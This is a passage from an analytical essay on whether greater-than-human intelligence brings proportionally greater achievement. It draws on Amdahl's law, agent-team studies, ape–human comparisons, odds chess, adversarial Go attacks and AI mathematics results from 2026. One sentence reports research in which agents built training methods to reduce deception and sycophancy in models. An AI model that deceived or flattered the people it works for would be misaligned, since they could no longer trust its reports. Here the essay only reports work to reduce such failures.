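One critic read Amodei's essay as implying that significantly smarter machines wouldn't accomplish much more, and disagreed. The critic doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks can't be bypassed, since machines could put many times more intellectual work into a problem than our whole civilisation has ever spent on any topic. This reply is strong where the bottleneck is a slow experiment, because people have often replaced slow methods with fast ones, and Amodei himself expects more of this. It is much weaker for chaotic systems, where a thousandfold improvement might extend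 a forecast by twenty days, and it fails for the speed of light.

The disagreement is about how easily intelligence can substitute for other inputs, and two simple formulas illustrate how much this affects output. Let I be the amount of intelligence available, with today's level as 1, and keep all other inputs fixed. If intelligence is a poor substitute for them, output might be 2/(1 + 1/I). A hundred times as much intelligence would then give 1.98 times today's output, and no further increase could double it. If intelligence is a good substitute, output might be ((1 + √I)/2)². A hundred times as much intelligence would then give about 30 times today's output, and output could keep growing without limit. With only 20% more intelligence than today, the two formulas give almost the same result, 1.09 and 1.10 times today's output.

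## Differences that do not occur between people

Amodei imagines an AI that exists in millions of copies and thinks many times faster than people do. No study of human ability has covered differences like these. Predictions based on differences between people extend patterns found among people, so they can only cover qualities in which people differ. A superintelligence might owe most of its lead to other qualities.

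### Three ways to be better

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that people can't do in practice. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

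Suppose a good mathematician would need ten years to find a proof. A speed superintelligence might find the same proof in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence might split the problem into thousands of cases and check them all at once. A quality superintelligence might find a two-page argument that no human mathematician would have thought of.

Bostrom says the three forms differ in "direct reach" because they are good at different tasks. But he thinks their "indirect reach" is the same, because each could lead to the others. For example, a very fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one.

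### What computers add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. For most of them, the nearest human equivalent is a tool or an organisation.

| Advantage | What a machine can or could do | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Read several books in seconds | Assistants who read and summarise |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or along many lines at once | More time |
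| Memory | Keep far more in mind, and memorise much of the internet | Notes and libraries |
| Independence from hardware | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Exact copying | Duplicate an expert along with everything it has learned | Training new staff |
| Shared learning | Pass one copy's experience directly to the others | Teaching and textbooks |

People differ in speed and memory, but often only by a factor of two or three, if Wechsler's data are a guide. They don't differ at all in how many copies of them exist, since each person exists only once. A study can only estimate the effect of something that varies among its subjects, so data on individuals, such as the Swedish and Finnish records, can't show what a second copy of an engineer would be worth.

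Organisations vary enormously in size, and people vary in how long they work on a problem. The first is the natural comparison for a machine that runs as many copies, and the second for a machine that is fast. Both are more useful here than differences in intelligence between people.

The possible differences in speed are very large. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that computer components can be ten million times as fast as neurons, though a machine may need many more steps than a brain for the same thought. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calculated that a mind of ordinary human quality running at a thousand times human speed could read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

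The number of AI copies could grow just as dramatically. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient programs together increase the effective computing power available to AI about tenfold every year. After ten years at that rate, developers could run about ten billion copies for each one they can run today. The trend may not last that long, and larger models would use up some of the gain.

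### A thousand copies against ten researchers

Suppose a project requires a hundred years of one person's thinking. Ninety-five of those years consist of separate tasks that different people could do at the same time. In the other five, every step depends on the result of the step before.

Computer scientists calculate the gain from extra workers with Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work is divisible and s workers share it, the work goes faster by a factor of

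S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 95%, the factor can never exceed 20, however many workers join. With p at 50%, it can never exceed 2.

A research group of ten would need 5 + 95/10 = 14.5 years. A thousand copies of a machine working at human speed would need 5 + 95/1,000, or about 5.1 years. If the copies also worked ten times as fast, they would need about six months. The last column of the table adds two years for laboratory experiments that no one can speed up.

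| Who does the work | Years of thinking | Years with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 102 |
| Research group of ten | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| One copy at ten times human speed | 10 | 12 |
| A thousand copies at human speed | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| A thousand copies at ten times human speed | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| One copy at ten thousand times human speed | 0.01 | 2.0 |

The thousand fast copies do a thousand times as much thinking per year as the research group, but they finish the thinking only 28 times as fast, and less than seven times as fast when the experiments are included. A single copy at ten thousand times human speed does as much thinking per year as the thousand fast copies, but it finishes the thinking in under four days because it also does the five years of dependent steps at that speed. *Superintelligence 5* argues on similar grounds that a fast mind can do anything a comparable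 collective can do, at least as well.

The copies would get much more done if they had many projects. Split into a hundred teams of ten, they would finish the thinking for a hundred such projects in about a year and a half, a thousand times the research group's output. Having many copies therefore helps a whole field more than it helps any one discovery.

The calculation leaves out the effort lost in working together. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this loss by multiplying the number of workers by an efficiency factor below one. If the thousand copies wasted 90% of their effort on the divisible tasks, they would do the work of a hundred, and the project would take only a month longer because the dependent steps take up most of the time.

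However, the wasted share may grow with the team. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs. If each copy spent one minute a week communicating with each of the others, this would take almost 17 hours of its week. If all messages go through a coordinator, only about a thousand pairs need to communicate, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck.

### Teams of AI systems

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, they gave teams of up to five identical agents sets of twenty programming tasks. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. It was 0.88 when the agents divided the work among themselves, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and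 started tasks before finishing the ones those tasks depended on.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work. The teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, to 70% worse, on a planning task in which each step limits the next. Without a central check, mistakes spread easily from one agent's work to the final result.

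But Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so every extra agent left less for the others. A company that runs a thousand copies can also buy a thousand times the computing power. The results show that dividing work makes it less efficient, but not that extra copies are useless. Still, *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that newer parallel systems also often fall short of the expected speedup.

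Exact copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy overlooks a flaw in a proof, a hundred others may overlook it too. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and a developer who wants the same benefit from copies has to make them differ.

Science is a much larger collective, and adding people to it seems to have had diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. Such lists are a crude measure, partly because historians can include only a limited number of great discoveries from each generation.

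The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read most of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment had to be much harder than the last. Copies of a machine that share what they learn could avoid much of the reading problem, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

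### From apes to people

Neither longer hours nor larger organisations give us much idea of a quality superintelligence. The usual comparison is with apes, since people can do many things that no chimpanzee could learn however long it tried. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, attributes humanity's dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and not to muscles or teeth. The argument from apes goes roughly like this:

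1. Human brains are built much like ape brains and are only about three times as large.
2. That modest difference gave people vastly more power than apes.
3. Another modest improvement could therefore give a machine vastly more power than people.

Hall illustrates the second step with population figures. In 2007 there were between 100,000 and 200,000 chimpanzees, while people had 100,000 babies about every eight hours. Chimpanzees use a few simple tools, but these hardly affect where they can live, while clothes and shelter have let people live almost everywhere.

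The comparison between chimpanzees and humans suggests that differences within a species are a poor guide to what a better kind of mind would do. A scientist who knew only chimpanzees might have found that the cleverest ones got somewhat more fruit, but nothing in those data would have pointed to cities or spacecraft. This is the only case where we can check such an extrapolation.

Brain size alone can't explain the difference. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet by the account he used, their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He warns that information about Neanderthals was quickly going out of date, but concludes that our ancestors had crossed some threshold in how they learned.

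### How much culture did

The timing also makes it hard to explain human achievements by brains alone. People went from making stone axes to designing spacecraft with little change in their brains. People with roughly modern brains have existed for some 300,000 years, and for about the first 96% of that time none of them farmed.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their power mainly to culture, the stock of knowledge and skills that each generation inherits and adds to. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived successfully. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. Their intelligence didn't make up for their lack of the knowledge that the Yandruwandha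 had built up over many generations.

Katja Grace makes a similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many people before him and from a society that coordinates millions of people.

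On this view, a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person shouldn't be able to match a whole society. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Similarly, someone twice as clever as everyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good, because they would buy the same phones as their neighbours.

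Culture can't fully explain the difference between people and apes, because apes don't benefit from it as we do. Chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes learned some signs or words but never came close to a child's command of language. Something about the human brain lets people take in what others know, and researchers disagree about what it is.

### Children and apes on the same tests

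*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people simply have more general intelligence than apes or have a special talent for learning from each other. In the first case, young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. In the second, they should do better on social tasks before they do better on physical ones.

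The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. In physical tasks, the participants had to keep track of a hidden reward, compare quantities or reach something with a stick. In social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do.

| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
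|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall. Chimpanzees were better at using the stick and at adding quantities, while children were better at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks the children got about twice as many right as either species of ape.

This supports the cultural explanation, but the comparison has weaknesses. The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The tester was always human, which may have helped children most on the social tasks. The tests may also be too easy or too crude to separate minds that differ in important ways. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes,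 and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens did too. If birds and apes get similar scores, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that the two are equally good at physical reasoning.

Learning from others and thinking for oneself may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Borneans living in similar conditions. We would expect this if animals with more chances to learn from each other evolve better brains in general, though the Sumatrans were also more cautious, which may have helped.

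If our advantage over other apes was mainly the ability to accumulate culture, the third step of the argument from apes is doubtful. Our ancestors gained enormously because they went from accumulating almost no culture to accumulating a great deal. A mind slightly better than ours can't make that change again, because we have already made it.

But machines might accumulate knowledge much faster than we do. People have to put what they know into words, and students then need years to absorb it. Copies of a machine could share their experience directly, so Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a superintelligence's culture would eventually develop much faster than ours. Grace also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. The cultural explanation gives reason to expect less from a single clever machine and more from a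 large group of machines that learn together.

### The claim that people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be to us as we are to apes. His argument starts from the idea of a Turing-complete computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A phone with enough added storage can run a supercomputer's weather model, though it may run too slowly for the forecast to be useful.

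In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that brains, like computers, are Turing-complete. He concludes that our hardware limits us only in speed and memory, and that we could add more of both with the same technology that a rival mind uses. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he adds that a computer can in principle imitate any physical process, which would include whatever a brain does.

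According to the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch also regards people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He believes that minds acquire this ability in a single jump, which would put apes on one side and people and all possible superintelligences on the other.

The astronomer Martin Rees argues that since apes can't understand quantum mechanics, there may be things that aliens understand and we can't. David Deutsch replies that if understanding them took a special part of the brain, we could add an artificial device to our brains that sends the same signals as that part.

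That reply shows that a person with the extra part could understand the idea, but it doesn't show that people without it can. Deutsch also thinks that sufficiently fine changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human mind. Even if he is right, unmodified apes can't do physics. A machine could be as far ahead of today's people as people are ahead of apes, even if someone could rebuild people to match it.

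Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributed this to their "software", meaning what they had learned and wanted to learn, and compared them with someone who will never want to learn Chinese enough to do it. Patel replied that identical twins have similar IQs even when raised apart, which is hard to explain if only upbringing and choices matter. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share, but couldn't say which.

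Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to think of it. Someone could follow written instructions for replying to letters in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. We can't check Deutsch's claim by looking for an idea that no person can grasp, because no person could recognise one.

### Possible in principle and possible in practice

Deutsch's claim is about what people could do with unlimited time and paper, which nobody has. The pseudonymous writer niplav accepts that a person with these and a pen could carry out any algorithm, but objects that almost no algorithm could be carried out in a finite universe.

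Two minds can be equivalent in Deutsch's sense even if one could never live long enough to follow the other's thoughts. In 1998 Bostrom estimated that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. Even at the lower estimate, a person working through another mind's program on paper, at one operation a second, would need about three million years to follow one second of its thinking.

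Memory causes a similar problem. Sotala stressed that people can simulate only a few causes at once. Writing the causes down helps, but a person who can keep only three of a hundred interacting causes in mind, and has to look up the rest, may never notice the pattern they form.

Extra speed doesn't always make up for poorer thinking. Suppose a chess player considers all thirty or so legal moves in every position. To look six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, the player has to examine about 729 million lines of play. A player who can see at a glance which three moves in each position deserve attention has to examine only 729.

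The first player would need to be a million times as fast to keep up, or a trillion times as fast if both looked twelve moves ahead. So no fixed amount of extra speed is equivalent to better judgement. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain and progress comes from finding ways to search less.

### More of the same, or something new

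A speed superintelligence is a quantitative extension of human intelligence because it does what people do in less time. The same is largely true of a collective superintelligence, although human organisations can't copy their members or merge what they have learned. Experience with long projects and large organisations is better evidence about both kinds than IQ studies are.

Studies of individuals are most relevant to superintelligence in quality, because the people they compare have no copies and think at roughly similar speeds. Hall observes that people generally credit Newton and Einstein with insights that others could not have reached in any amount of time. If that is true, differences in quality already exist among people, and a machine could have more of whatever Einstein had. But it could also have abilities that no person has to any degree, and we could learn as little about those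 from studying people as we can about uniquely human abilities from studying clever chimpanzees.

A machine might count as a superintelligence even if its thinking were no better in quality than that of the best human experts. Suppose a developer ran thirty thousand copies of such a machine, each at a little over ten times human speed. If the copies coordinated as well as people do, they would do more in a year than thirty thousand experts do in ten, which is roughly DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. They would still fall short on any task where the experts would spend most of the ten years waiting for experiments.

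## What machines above the human range have done

Machines already far outperform the best people in some domains, so we can observe what such a lead brings instead of extrapolating. Chess programs passed the highest human rating about twenty years ago, and in 2026 AI systems overtook mathematicians at solving open problems. If the fourth premise is true, and more ability keeps bringing more achievement beyond the human range, we should see it in these domains.

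### Chess without a rook

The best chess engines are rated more than 600 points above the best human, but on equal terms that only means they almost never lose. Odds games, in which the engine starts with a piece missing, give a better idea of the size of the lead because they show how much material the engine's skill can make up for. Nineteenth-century masters likewise played amateurs without one of their own knights or rooks.

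An engine can be superhuman at ordinary chess and still do badly when it starts with a handicap. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes a rapid match he played against the engine Komodo, which played without a knight. Komodo won the first game after Smerdon blundered a piece, but Smerdon won the match convincingly.

The engine Leela Chess Zero has done much better at odds games since its developers trained neural networks specially for them. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds bots on his home computers, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players. The other results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

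| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | Mostly 3 minutes | Leela won 6, lost 1, drew 7 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes | Leela won 18, lost 5, drew 8 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes | Xiong won 20–14 |
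| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn match |

Players also got a few extra seconds for each move in most of these games. Masters played more than 400 games against the queen-for-knight bot at Xiong's time limit, and only Xiong came out ahead. Games against the general public are weaker evidence, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that figures from them overstate Leela's strength. The 17 players at rook odds competed for prize money in Jerusalem.

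Kaufman estimates that with 90 minutes for the human, a match would be even if Leela gave a rook to a player rated 2400, or a knight to one rated 2600. The top engine rating was about 3550 in 2020, so a lead of roughly 1,150 points makes up for a rook. On equal terms, a lead that size would make the engine an 800-to-one favourite. (Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so they only roughly match people's.)

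By the same estimate, a player rated 2800 should score about 76% against Leela at knight odds. So the world's best players would usually beat even a machine this far above them if it started a knight down and they had plenty of time.

The time allowed for a game makes a large difference. Leela started without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top fifty, in games of about three minutes a side, and won 39, lost 9 and drew 11. Its performance rating was almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, where people had about 24 times as long for a sixty-move game. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the slower ones. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, was leading 4–3 with one game left in a match where he had hours to think and Leela started without a knight.

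Leela's wins depend on people's mistakes, because a perfect player with an extra rook would win every game. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, measured by comparing a player's moves with an engine's choices, and some people lost with 92%. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, explains that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds often has to make its position even worse to get chances. Komodo was ahead of people in ordinary chess but lacked this skill, so the size of a machine's lead doesn't determine how large a disadvantage in resources it can overcome. The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem won by simplifying the game. In other contests too, people facing a stronger machine may do better with more time and a simpler situation.

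### How amateurs' tactics beat superhuman Go programs

Superhuman programs also make mistakes, and in Go people have learned how to cause them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

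It did this without playing Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. In its best-known line of play, it lets KataGo form a ring around a group of its stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned the method and can use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks were still vulnerable.

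Under the Elo formula, the attacking program's 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points ahead. But KataGo beats human champions, champions beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program. No set of ratings fits this circle of results, so the problem of ranking minds can arise even within a single game.

Evidence about people would not have led anyone to expect this. Human champions have weaknesses, but none of them loses almost every game to an opponent whom amateurs can beat. KataGo is better than people on average in ordinary games, but that lead disappears against someone who has searched for a weakness. But finding KataGo's weakness took a program that could practise against it without limit, and people may not have that chance with a machine that someone else controls.

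### Famous problems in mathematics

Proving a theorem, unlike winning at chess, doesn't require someone else to lose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that a theorem stays proved, so later mathematicians can build on it. Mathematics is therefore a better test than chess of what superhuman ability can achieve.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, less than a year after AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in a competition for school pupils. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with many more such pairs. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week and disproved another major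 conjecture.

By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a polynomial mapping can be reversed near every point, a single polynomial mapping reverses it everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

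On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

VP ≠ VNP is about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas combine one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. Shortcuts let computers find the determinant quickly. The theorem implies that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, so the number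 of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The pace was therefore more than sixty times the average for those years. People with heavy AI assistance solved some of the problems, so the figure describes mathematics with AI and not AI alone.

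### Insight, breadth and number of attempts

A sixtyfold increase could come from much better mathematicians or from sixty times as many ordinary ones. In the Finnish data, each added SD of ability roughly doubled a man's chance of being an inventor. If the same were true of solving famous problems, every mathematician would have to become about six SDs abler to produce the increase. We can't tell from the total whether the machines are more like better mathematicians or more numerous ones, but the details of how they got their results help.

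On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result. About 63% of the results were complete solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Breadth explains much of that total. A person who spent one month on each of 4,000 problems would need 333 years, and would first have to learn almost every branch of mathematics. Even with the model's success rate, this person would solve only about one problem a year.

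But the model didn't need a huge number of attempts at each problem. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together cost $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Specialists had thought about many of these problems for years, so a one-in-eleven chance of success after three hours is far better than any of them would have had.

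Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for those either, though that is where trying many candidates helps most. djbinder found a similar share among AI's solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly lower than the quarter among human solutions of the past decade. No search through examples could prove VP ≠ VNP, because the proof has to rule out every possible shortcut.

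Insight and breadth are hard to separate. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model hadn't invented the trick, but it needed insight to see that the trick applied to both problems, and very wide reading to know the trick at all. A person with the same insight who had never read those papers might have missed both solutions.

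The practical benefits are still small. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and the new one reduces the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a million numbers, that saves far less than a billionth of the steps. Aaronson had no doubt that some of the ideas would become useful once people understood them or let AI work out how to apply them.

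The current pace on djbinder's list also can't last. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 of the 100 would run out in about 13 months. Tao (2026) warned in September that mathematicians are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most teach us nothing. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* likewise stresses that mathematical results differ in significance. If achievement means solving famous problems, returns to ability will fall when few are left, however able the machines become.

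### Judging and choosing research

Trying a problem many times helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. After 300 independent tries, it has a 95% chance of having proved it at least once, and a proof checker can pick out a correct proof. If nobody could check the proofs, the failed attempts would make a correct one harder to find.

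Research proposals have no such checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with their choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other new models had also done no better than about chance.

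With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Tossing a coin for each pair would match or beat Fable's score about 4% of the time, and the score below chance could easily be bad luck. The benchmark also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so it would penalise a model whose judgement was better than theirs. But unless the researchers' preferences are worthless, a better judge should still agree with them more often than chance.

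Models do much better on safety problems with a measurable goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can detect. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The agents could test one method after another and keep whatever raised the score, so this result again reflects both good ideas and many attempts.

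Studies of "research taste", the judgement of what to work on and how, show a similar contrast:

| Study | Where AI did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Designing experiments for a given problem | Not tested |
| *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* | Designing studies in political science | Picking better questions |
| *IdeaTaste* | Covering a field's tasks and methods | Arriving at the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use |

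*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a model's experiments need to reach the same result as an expert's. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert on each task. This is a clear lead in a skill that people often regard as intuition, but the study had only eight tasks, so the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of them with 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in expected chance of success, and the proposals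 whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, so the models weren't simply finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

Choosing a research question may be harder for models because developers have less to train them on. A developer can reward a model for a correct proof or working code within minutes, but may have to wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking. If that is the reason, the gap could close once someone finds a faster way to grade questions.

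### Software and the economy

When machines are very good at one part of a job, the finished product may not improve as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Amdahl's law is one explanation. A rise of 180% means that programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast. If writing code had made up about 36% of the work and the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Some of the extra code may also have been of little value, which would limit the rise in releases even without a bottleneck.

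The effects on the whole economy are smaller still. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the US Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but most of the money went on imports.

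These percentages measure the effect of spending money on AI, so they would be about the same if the finished data centres did nothing useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found only small effects on productivity and jobs, in an analysis they mostly finished in June. They add that most firms were using AI little or not at all. The small effects are therefore weak evidence about what the machines could do in firms that used them fully. Economic output is also a poor measure of science, since a proof that anyone can read for free adds almost nothing to output.

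### Two readings of 2026

Machines solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and the economy hardly changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this pattern to continue. They think AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations determine how fast it changes society. They don't treat obstacles such as slow clinical trials as permanent, and propose studying how to speed up drug testing.

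They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote from start to finish. The results on research taste mostly fit this view, though the models' lead in designing experiments shows that they can also do well at some work that requires judgement.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

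| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | 2026 |
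| Large effects on output and employment (most forecasters) | Not yet | Not yet |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still underestimated AI progress. One reason was that Todd used the wrong units, treating a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when the steady trend was for scores to double. Todd also believed that solving hard problems with known answers might be far from having new insights. AI systems got from one to the other in less than a year. The belief seems reasonable if we think of people, since a student who wins a mathematics medal usually needs many more years to do important research.

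The two readings are compatible, as the last row of the table shows. Forecasters were far too cautious about what machines could do, but most of them correctly expected the economy to stay much as it was. The remaining disagreement is about how long institutions can keep determining how fast the economy changes. Revenue is useful evidence because it depends on what customers do with AI, and it grew faster than superforecasters expected. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US output, and it would have to double about five more times to reach 10%. Neither the forecasts nor the revenue figures show whether firms can reorganise fast enough for that.

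### Superior in some domains

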